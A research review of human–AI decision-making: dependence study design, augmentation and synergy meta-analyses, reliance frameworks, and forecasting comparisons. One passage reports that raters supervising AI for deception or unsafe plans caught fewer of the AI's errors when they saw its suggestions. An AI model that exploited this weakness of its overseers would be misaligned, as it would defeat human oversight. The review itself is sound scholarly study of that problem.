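If the test without AI always comes last, tiredness can look like dependence. Trattner describes this flaw in a study of 552 US adults who practised judging ten health claims, either from sources alone or with a scripted assistant that always gave the correct verdict. Afterwards, the people with the assistant judged four new claims with it and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% among those who had seen the verdict first, and from 92.1% to 64.3% among those who had seen the evidence first. Fatigue could explain some of that drop. Choosing at random which claims came with help would have separated fatigue from dependence.

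People may also do worse for a few minutes after a chatbot disappears halfway through an experiment, because they are annoyed or have to change how they work. The second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* partly addressed this by giving the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared at the same moment. The guidelines similarly recommend a placeholder interface for the control group. A delayed test also helps, because the disruption is over by then.

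Excluding participants after practice has begun can undo the randomisation. In the first experiment of the same paper, the researchers removed people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This left 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the control group, probably because people who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. The final test compared an AI group that still included weak participants with a control group that had lost most of them, which made the AI look more harmful. The second experiment used a pre-test to decide whom to exclude, and exclusion rates were similar in the two groups.

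Dropout has the same effect when people leave for reasons connected with the AI. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both, and 97.2% came back for the second. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had much more trouble with a study that began in August 2025. In that study, 57 software developers did some tasks with the latest AI tools and some without. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks in the no-AI condition. METR was measuring speed rather than learning, but a study of dependence would be at least as vulnerable, because the most dependent people are the most likely to refuse to work without AI.

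Participants in the control group may also use AI secretly. In the earlier example, suppose a quarter of them practise with a chatbot at home and end up at 58% like the AI group. The control group's average then falls from 66% to 64%, which shrinks the measured effect from −8 to −6 points. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an "amnesty" at the end when people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Some practitioners remove participants who cheated, but this biases the comparison if struggling people are more likely to cheat. The guidelines are right to make the main analysis a comparison of everyone as originally assigned, with compliance as a secondary check.

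Cheating on the final test can hide dependence. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students with AI access broke the rules more often on the immediate test, but nobody broke them on the test a week later. The researchers estimated that the rule-breaking on the immediate test could account for 17% to 22% of the 7.2-point gain.

AI also speeds people up, so the two groups may practise for different lengths of time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, links generative AI to less study time on maths problems and less knowledge gained from them. Researchers can fix the practice time, as Contractor and Reyes did, to test whether an hour with AI teaches more than an hour without it. They can instead fix the number of problems and let people stop when they finish, which may be closer to how people do homework. Both designs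 are valid, but a tool could do well under the first and badly under the second.

Low incentives make it hard to tell ability from effort. In the fraction experiments, participants were paid the same whether or not they answered correctly, so some who did badly without the AI may have been able to solve the problems but not thought it worthwhile. Contractor and Reyes instead gave students a lottery ticket for each correct answer. The guidelines also recommend recording how long people work and how often they revise their answers.

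The AI may change during a long study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and warned that over three months researchers could end up "comparing apples and oranges". Researchers can ask the developer for a fixed version, though it may be out of date by the time they publish. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product rather than of a particular model.

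The final test can also favour one group. If the chatbot teaches Dana to look at shadows and every fake picture in the test has a bad shadow, she will do well even if she has become no better at checking anything else. The control group may have learned to search for the event, which would barely help them on this test. To avoid this, researchers can write the test before they see any conversations with the AI, and include fakes that call for different kinds of checking.

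### How large would a months-long study have to be?

The number of people depends mainly on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two equal groups, an approximate formula is

people per group = 2 × (a + b)² / d²

Here d is the standardised effect size, a depends on how strict the researchers are about false alarms, and b depends on how sure they want to be of detecting a real effect. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a is 1.96, but the guidelines recommend p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which raises a to 2.81. For an 80% chance of detection, b is 0.84.

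Suppose the researchers want to detect the eight-point loss from the earlier example, and final scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Then d is 8/20 = 0.4, and they need 2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / 0.4², or about 167 people per group. The usual threshold would require about 98 per group. If 30% are likely to drop out over several months, they should recruit 167/0.7, or about 239 per group and 478 in total.

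Detecting a four-point loss would take four times as many people. The guidelines give a similar multiple for testing whether an effect differs between groups such as beginners and experts. Few studies are this large. The median sample in the trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which met minimum requirements for statistical power.

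Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring more precisely. If pre-test scores correlate at 0.6 with final scores, adjusting for them removes 36% of the variance, and 107 people per group are enough. Longer tests also help. Contractor and Reyes's results imply a standard deviation of about 26 points on their five-question test and 19 on their ten-question test. The study also needs a large pool of headlines, because asking more people about the same ten can't show that the result would hold for others.

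In a six-month study, researchers could test people without AI at the start, after two and four months, and at the end. In the final test, they could also offer the AI on a random half of the items to measure assisted accuracy. Further tests two weeks and three months later would show whether any difference lasts. Each unassisted test also gives people practice, which might protect the AI group from the loss of skill the researchers are looking for. To check this, they could have a random half of each group skip the tests at two and four months.

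The hardest part may be finding people willing to go without AI for half a year. Researchers could restrict it only for the task in the study, or work with an organisation that is introducing an AI tool in stages and randomly choose which teams get it first. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considers such staged introductions an underused opportunity, since many companies can't give a new tool to everyone at once. The remaining teams would have to wait for the tool until after the delayed test, because the comparison ends once they get it.

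## Do people decide better with AI advice, and better than the AI alone?

Most experiments on AI advice measure only assisted accuracy. Researchers call the result *augmentation* if people do better with the AI than people do alone, and *synergy* if they also do better than the AI alone. The chatbot group in the imaginary month of headline checking showed augmentation but not synergy.

Whether augmentation or synergy matters depends on who could make the decision. A hospital that must by law leave the diagnosis to a doctor needs to know whether doctors do better with the AI than without it (augmentation). A hospital that could let the AI decide also needs to know whether the doctor and AI together do better than either alone (synergy).

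### The pooled evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most used older systems that classify or predict, not chatbots. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

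People working with AI did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

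Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of October 26, 2026. Augmentation was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with AI has about a 65% chance of outperforming a random person without it. Only 54 experiments, which supplied 171 of the effect sizes, also tested the AI alone. In those, synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

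The two collections of studies hardly overlap, so the pattern seems to have persisted with the move to generative AI. The synergy estimate is lower than in 2024, but because the confidence intervals overlap, the drop is weak evidence that combining people with AI has become less worthwhile.

Neither average predicts much about a particular tool. About 93% of the variation in augmentation, and 94% of the variation in synergy, comes from something other than chance differences between samples. The experiments also measured different outcomes, including accuracy, speed and creative quality, so an effect of 0.53 does not mean that people's judgments became that much more accurate.

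People gained more from AI in experiments where it was stronger than they were, and in experiments where it explained its answers. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory. They tested each feature of the experiments separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap, so experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor dividing the work had a significant effect.

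Reported augmentation was also larger in smaller experiments. That can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard method for estimating the number of missing studies gave zero. Removing outlying experiments lowered augmentation to 0.45 and moved synergy to −0.20, so neither result depends on a few extreme cases.

AI agents did most of the work on the update. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened the abstracts, and GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the numbers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 checked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but they describe this as a sanity check. Even if a check of 30 papers finds no errors, up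 to about 10% of all the papers could still contain them. The agents considered only peer-reviewed papers in English, and because peer review takes time, the newest models are probably underrepresented.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

People who never find out whether the AI was right will struggle to learn when to trust it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants in any condition *outcome feedback*, the correct answer after each case. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice beforehand.

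They then estimated synergy separately for conditions with and without feedback. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The clearest result, in the bottom row, is that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the AI gave explanations and people never learned whether it was right. In studies with explanations, feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (0 to 0.94), compared with 0.34 across all studies (−0.01 to 0.69). Where the AI gave no explanations, there was no sign that feedback mattered.

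One plausible reason is that an explanation gives people something to check, but they need feedback to learn which explanations tend to come with right answers. Without that feedback, an explanation may only make the AI more convincing.

These comparisons are correlational, because none of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that suit people better, or use AIs whose mistakes are easier to spot. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each feature in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction, but unmeasured differences could remain. The estimate for feedback combined with explanations rests on just 24 effect sizes.

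They found some more direct evidence in three studies that had published data on individual cases. Participants gradually learned to side with a better-performing AI when there were useful cues about whom to trust, but not when there were none. Feedback therefore can't help much if the AI's mistakes look just like its right answers. Outside the laboratory, feedback is also often late or missing. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a news story may never learn whether the answer was correct.

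### Where the lost accuracy goes

Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. This distinction explains how people using an AI can do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they trust it too little, and yet often accept many of its mistakes, which suggests they trust it too much.

Suppose Dana and a chatbot each judge whether 200 headlines are true or false. They agree on 100 and are right about 90 of those. They disagree on the other 100, so exactly one of them is right each time. The chatbot is right in 80% of the 60 disagreements about national politics, but in only 30% of the 40 about Dana's home town.

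Dana sees the chatbot's answers and decides which to accept. She follows it in half of the disagreements on each subject.

| Who decides | Disagreements in which the chatbot's answer wins | Headlines right |
|---|---|---|
| Dana alone | 0 of 100 | 65% |
| The chatbot alone | 100 of 100 | 75% |
| Dana with the chatbot | 50 of 100 | 70% |
| An ideal judge who must follow the chatbot as often as Dana does | 50 of 100 | 80% |
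| An ideal judge with a free choice | 60 of 100 | 83% |

The *rational baseline* is the better source's own score, here the chatbot's 75%. The *rational benchmark* is the best score anyone could expect from choosing between the two answers case by case. An ideal judge who knew how often each source was right on each subject would score 83% by following the chatbot on politics and Dana on local news. That judge follows the chatbot in 60% of the disagreements, so 60% is the appropriate level of reliance for this set of headlines.

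Dana's reliance is 50%, which is slightly too low. To find out how much this costs her, Guo and colleagues calculate what an ideal judge would score if forced to follow the chatbot exactly as often as she does. The judge would use all 50 acceptances on politics, where the chatbot is strongest, and would score 80%. The difference between 83% and 80% is due to Dana's level of reliance. The remaining drop, from 80% to her actual 70%, comes from following the chatbot on the wrong headlines:

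reliance loss = (83 − 80)/(83 − 75) = 0.375
discrimination loss = (80 − 70)/(83 − 75) = 1.25

"Discrimination" here means distinguishing cases where the AI is the better judge from cases where the person is, not distinguishing true claims from false ones. Dividing by what an ideal combination could add to the better source makes experiments with different amounts of room for improvement comparable. The two losses sum to 1.625, and any total above 1 means the person did worse than the better source alone.

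The split affects how best to help Dana. If a campaign persuaded her to trust the chatbot more, and she followed it in 60% of disagreements on both subjects, her accuracy would rise to only 71%. If she instead learned that it was poor at local news, she could reach 80% without following it more often.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments with predictive AI systems. In one of them, a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of similar accuracy. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answers did not clearly improve their performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that nearly all the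 loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions rather than from how often they followed it.

Another reanalysis, of a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal judge would have gained little by combining their answers with the AI's, so real participants had almost no chance of showing synergy. The negative averages in the meta-analyses therefore reflect both which tasks researchers chose and how well people use AI.

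In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who recorded their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Recording a prediction first seems to have brought people closer to the right overall rate of deferring to the AI without helping them choose when to defer.

The framework has practical limits. Researchers need to know what people would have answered without the AI, and the final answer has to be either that answer or the AI's. It doesn't fit a forecaster who starts at 60%, sees a model's forecast of 90% and settles on 80%. The ideal judge can also set too high a benchmark. If every review is unique, the data can't show how often each source is right about similar reviews, and a judge who treats each review as its own category effectively knows the right answers. Guo and colleagues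 also grouped similar cases together, which gives a more cautious benchmark, and reached the same conclusions.

### Could anyone have known the right answer?

Researchers can also use the idea of an ideal judge to find faults in an experiment. If even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the best choice from the information provided, researchers cannot fairly conclude that real participants chose badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many studies of AI advice have this problem. Hullman and Hartline also helped develop the reliance framework.

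They say participants need to know the possible outcomes, their choices and how the researchers will score them. Participants also need enough information to work out how likely each outcome is after seeing the AI's output. In one of their examples, people use an AI's predictions of delays to decide whether to book flights, but the researchers never tell them how common delays are.

Suppose an AI flags 80% of the flights that will be late and 20% of those that will be on time. If half of all flights are late, a flagged flight has an 80% chance of delay. If only one in ten is late, the chance is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Two sensible participants who make different guesses about how common delays are should therefore respond differently to the same warning. A researcher who counts every acceptance of a wrong prediction as over-reliance would partly be measuring those guesses.

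Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 had at least one condition that gave participants enough information to identify the best choice. In 25 of the 39, the researchers paid participants by one rule but evaluated their answers by another.

This criticism applies to the claim that people trusted the AI too much or too little, not to the meta-analyses' main estimates. A randomised trial can still show that an AI improved people's accuracy, regardless of what anyone knew about the odds.

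Hullman and colleagues object to grading people's decisions when a study doesn't tell them the odds, since participants would then score well only if their background assumptions happened to match the researchers'. One could argue that leaving out the odds is realistic, because people outside the laboratory rarely know them either. Hullman and colleagues do accept studies that describe how people behave in such situations without grading them.

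### A fact-checking experiment with clearer rules

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) meets most of these requirements. In July 2024, the researchers asked 1,501 US adults to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database of true and false claims based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o had no internet access. The researchers told participants that 65.4% of the statements in the database were true and that GPT-4o's probabilities were calibrated. They paid participants for accuracy using a proper scoring rule and showed them the correct answer after each statement.

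Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%). A lack of feedback can't explain the absence of synergy here. But GPT-4o gave no explanations, and Berger and colleagues found the largest benefit from combining feedback with explanations.

Overall accuracy was tied, but there were large differences between statements. When GPT-4o put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they had or found information that its estimate didn't reflect. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had just followed it.

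This suggested letting GPT-4o decide the cases where its probability is high or low and leaving the rest to people. In September 2024 the researchers tested this approach on about 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order. The table adds GPT-4o's own score for comparison.

| Arrangement | Statements right |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without GPT-4o | 68.9% |
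| People decide everything and see GPT-4o's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see only whether the probability is low, middling or high | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o decides everything | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o decides the clearer cases, and people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o decides the clearer cases, and people decide the rest after seeing its probability | 74.9% |

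GPT-4o's advice made people more accurate, but when they had the final say on every statement, they did no better than GPT-4o alone. Dividing the statements between people and GPT-4o did achieve synergy, beating GPT-4o alone by 1.6 points. Almost all of this gain came from choosing who should decide each statement. Showing people the probability on their share of the statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Because the same people worked under every arrangement, this comparison is much stronger evidence for dividing the work than the correlation in the meta-analysis.

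People overrode GPT-4o too often mainly because they overestimated their own information. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight GPT-4o's probabilities properly would add only 0.1. That analysis was not preregistered, and it assumes that everyone combines information in the same way. Agarwal also worked on an earlier study that found the opposite pattern in radiologists, who judged their own information well but gave the AI too little weight. Professionals may have a better idea of what they know.

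Participants also made less effort when GPT-4o gave a confident rating. They spent about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true. The researchers found only a small effect on the quality of people's own information.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the researchers estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol alone classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. The researchers predicted that if people saw the model's probabilities and made every decision, accuracy would be 83.0%, which is 3.4 points lower. With the best division of labour between people and the model, people would decide only 13.9% of the statements and accuracy would be 86.7%, 0.3 points higher than the model's alone.

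These are predictions, not results from new participants. They assume that people would respond to a given probability from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o, though people might well defer more to a model they know is better. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that the database's official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, so the model's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, which would leave even less for people to correct.

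### What an average can hide

Overall accuracy can be misleading when people are involved mainly to catch the AI's mistakes. With AI advice, they may become more accurate on cases the AI would have got right without them, but less accurate on the cases where they needed to correct it.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in tasks related to supervising AI systems, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. The researchers collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items in July and August 2026. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short rationale, or worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had set up and partly filled in. The researchers used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer to each item.

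Raters working alone were right on 62.5% of the items, and those who saw Sonnet's suggestions were right on 61.7%. With the suggestions, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items that Sonnet had answered correctly when tested by itself, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it had answered wrongly. Because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, the gain added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy and the loss subtracted about 5.6, so they nearly cancelled out.

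With Gemini, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, which would normally count as augmentation. But accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People had become much less likely to correct Gemini's errors, but someone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that it had made them better supervisors.

Offering several answers did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, raters seldom chose the right one, even though the answers appeared in random order. Among raters who picked a listed answer, only 11% chose the right one on a lie-detection test and 16% on a test of emotional intelligence.

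These are observational comparisons, so they don't establish that the assistance caused the changes. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. Some groups were also very small. For example, 11 people judged the safety of AI agents' plans without help, and 21 did so with Sonnet's suggestions. Raters did not always see the answer that Sonnet or Gemini had given when tested alone, partly because the models could search the web on two of the eight datasets when tested alone but not when assisting.

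Still, if one group had simply contained better raters, it should have been more accurate on both kinds of item. Instead, accuracy rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong, as one would expect if people were following its advice. This is consistent with the finding that participants in the fact-checking experiment overrode GPT-4o too often, because people can, like Dana, reject an AI's advice in many cases where it is right and accept it in many where it is wrong.

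In principle, people could have corrected many of Sonnet's mistakes. Unassisted raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. Raters who had seen Sonnet's suggestions corrected fewer of its mistakes, so picking perfectly between their answers and Sonnet's could have reached only about 72%.

The selectors Shi and colleagues could build did much worse. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one 73% of the time. Agreement among human raters was higher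 for the correct answer 64% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues' division of labour worked better, but they had an easier problem. All their statements came from one database, which they had also used to calibrate GPT-4o's probabilities. Shi and colleagues needed rules that worked across eight very different datasets, including two they had not used to fit the rules.

They suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's, or giving them evidence without a verdict. They cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion.

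## Does AI help people forecast?

In most of the experiments on AI advice, the right answers already existed, so the AI could have learned them in training. Forecasting avoids this problem. If people predict in November how many migrants will reach Europe by sea in December, neither they, the AI nor the researchers can look up the answer. In January, the researchers can check the forecasts against the official count to see whose was closest.

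This only works if everyone forecasts before the event. Testing a model on settled questions is quicker, but its training data or a web search can reveal the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, describes an AI system that slightly outscored a human crowd on 177 settled questions. The result did not replicate on a different set of questions.

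### A biased assistant that helped

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts from 991 people recruited online, all of whom had a chatbot to consult. On November 21, 2023, the participants forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average.

Two groups used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo without internet access. One group's model was told to reason like a *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The other group's model was told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group used DaVinci-003, a weaker OpenAI model that was told not to forecast.

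The researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth, in units of the control group's standard deviation on that question. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the biased one. The assistants reduced error by 24% and 28% respectively, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

One question, about Bitcoin's "hash rate" (a measure of the network's computing power), largely explains why the biased assistant did so well. Some participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin in dollars instead. The median answer in the biased group was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers decided to try leaving it out only after seeing the results,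 so the ranking of the two assistants is uncertain, but the biased assistant beat the control with or without the question.

The results for each question help explain why. The second column shows how far off the assistants were when the researchers asked them directly for a forecast.

| Question | Assistants' own forecasts (superforecasting / biased) | Control group's error | Error with superforecasting assistant | Error with biased assistant |
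|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% / +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Arrivals in Europe by sea | +20% / +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% / +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | −4% / +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers published | −55% / +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–ruble exchange rate | −15% / +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

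People with the superforecasting assistant were more accurate on only three of the six questions, but they should have been more accurate on all six if everyone had simply copied their assistant's number. People probably did some copying, though. The biased assistant barely helped with arrivals by sea, where its forecast was almost six times too high, and people who used it to forecast the exchange rate did worse than the control group.

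Errors of scale may explain more of the benefit. Participants could type any number, and someone who doesn't know roughly how many flights operate in a day might be wrong by a factor of ten. Even an estimate that is 46% too high would help that person a lot. On the flights question, the standard deviation of people's errors was 1.00 in the control group and 0.10 with the biased assistant, as one would expect if the assistant had prevented the wildest guesses. If so, the assistant may have supplied basic facts more than it improved people's judgment, and it might help less with questions that ask for a probability.

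Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder. They couldn't test this, because GPT-4-Turbo differed from the control model in both ability and how readily it gave forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that the experiment does not isolate the cause. Researchers could learn more by giving one group only the AI's number and another a discussion without a number.

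The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't directly show that people forecast better with AI than without it. It had only six questions, so the result may not hold for other questions. Nobody made later forecasts without the AI, so the experiment shows gains in accuracy only while people were using it.

### Three ways of using a chatbot

An average gain can also hide large differences in how people use the AI. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot with 78 people in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other 14 each had one of four models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3, GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro). Teammates worked together but entered their own forecasts. Each team received ten questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on future events. The questions resolved between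 November 2025 and January 2026.

Afterwards, Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it. "Automators" mostly adopted the model's answer, "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it, questioning its reasoning and their own.

| | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
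| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 0.035 |

The Cyborgs did about as well as the market, but the Validators would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Overall, the 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, which was hardly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone.

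People who already forecast well may be the ones who argue with a chatbot productively, so teaching everyone to work like a Cyborg might not improve their forecasts. Ming also measured personality and ability, and the Cyborgs scored so much higher on intellectual humility (d = 4.1) that a random Cyborg would almost always outscore a random person from the other two styles. Differences that large are rare in psychology, and this one is based on only nine Cyborgs, which is a reason to wait for a replication. Nine people is also only three teams' worth, and teammates discuss the same questions, so their scores are not independent.

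The labels are also puzzling. Even the weakest model scored 0.071 alone, so people who copied a model's answers should have done better than the Automators' 0.104, unless they got harder questions.

In a separate group of 30 people, Ming tried a model that prompted people to reason but withheld answers. Cyborgs made up 30% of this group, compared with 21% in the main study. The would-be Automators scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Participants rated their satisfaction with the model at 1 or 2 out of 10. Ming calls the pilot preliminary and plans a larger, preregistered study that will assign participants a style of use where possible.

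### Do people still add anything?

Most people in these experiments were not expert forecasters. The best human forecasters are harder for AI to match, but the gap has narrowed quickly.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. Across all questions, the institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system (p = 0.41), or between the superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are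 equally good, and the institute says only that AI models have "likely" reached parity.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had last forecast for the benchmark in July 2024. They had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that comparisons with the 2024 forecasts become less reliable over time. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark is unfair to AI because it compares single AI systems with the median of a human crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members.

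ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score on each question from theirs. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the data, found that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022. The uncertainty in each figure is much larger than the difference between them. The superforecasters' figure comes from 39 people who forecast on a single day, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved.

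The superforecasters and many of the AI systems had also seen a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. Some of the AI systems may have mostly repeated it. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 on its index without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would score 50, and submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models made a good forecast worse by changing it, as did many of the people who received AI advice.

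Metaculus avoids some of these problems by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions at about the same time and hiding the people's forecasts from the AI systems. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. On a scale where zero is a tie and negative scores favour the professionals, the AI team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

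The gap was even smaller that summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team scored −0.26 (p = 0.935) and that only four professionals beat every AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would answer the complaint about its 2024 baseline, but it does not seem to have published results by early December.

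De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the professionals in the Metaculus contests do this, a tie means that people with some AI help did about as well as AI systems without people. It is unknown how well the same professionals would forecast without AI.

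Two teams can also tie while making different mistakes. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the AI team's wins were larger. When two forecasters make different mistakes, their combined forecast may be more accurate than either one alone.

### How a worse forecast can improve a better one

Suppose an AI gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and eight of them happen. Dana is too pessimistic about all ten, but she correctly suspects that four are less likely than the rest.

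| | Six events, all of which happen | Four events, two of which happen | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Dana | 70% | 30% | 0.170 |
| Average of the two | 75% | 55% | 0.139 |

Dana's forecasts are less accurate than the AI's, but the average of the two is more accurate than either. Including the AI's forecasts offsets her pessimism, and hers add information about which events are doubtful.

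Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this happens. They distinguish whether one source should replace another from whether it can improve a combination. With Dana and the AI, the combined forecast is

combined = AI + λ(Dana − AI)

where λ is the weight on Dana's disagreement. A λ of 0 ignores her, and 0.5 is a simple average. Let M be the average of (Dana − AI)(AI − outcome), and let A be the average of (Dana − AI)². Then:

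best λ = −M/A
largest possible reduction in the AI's Brier score = M²/A

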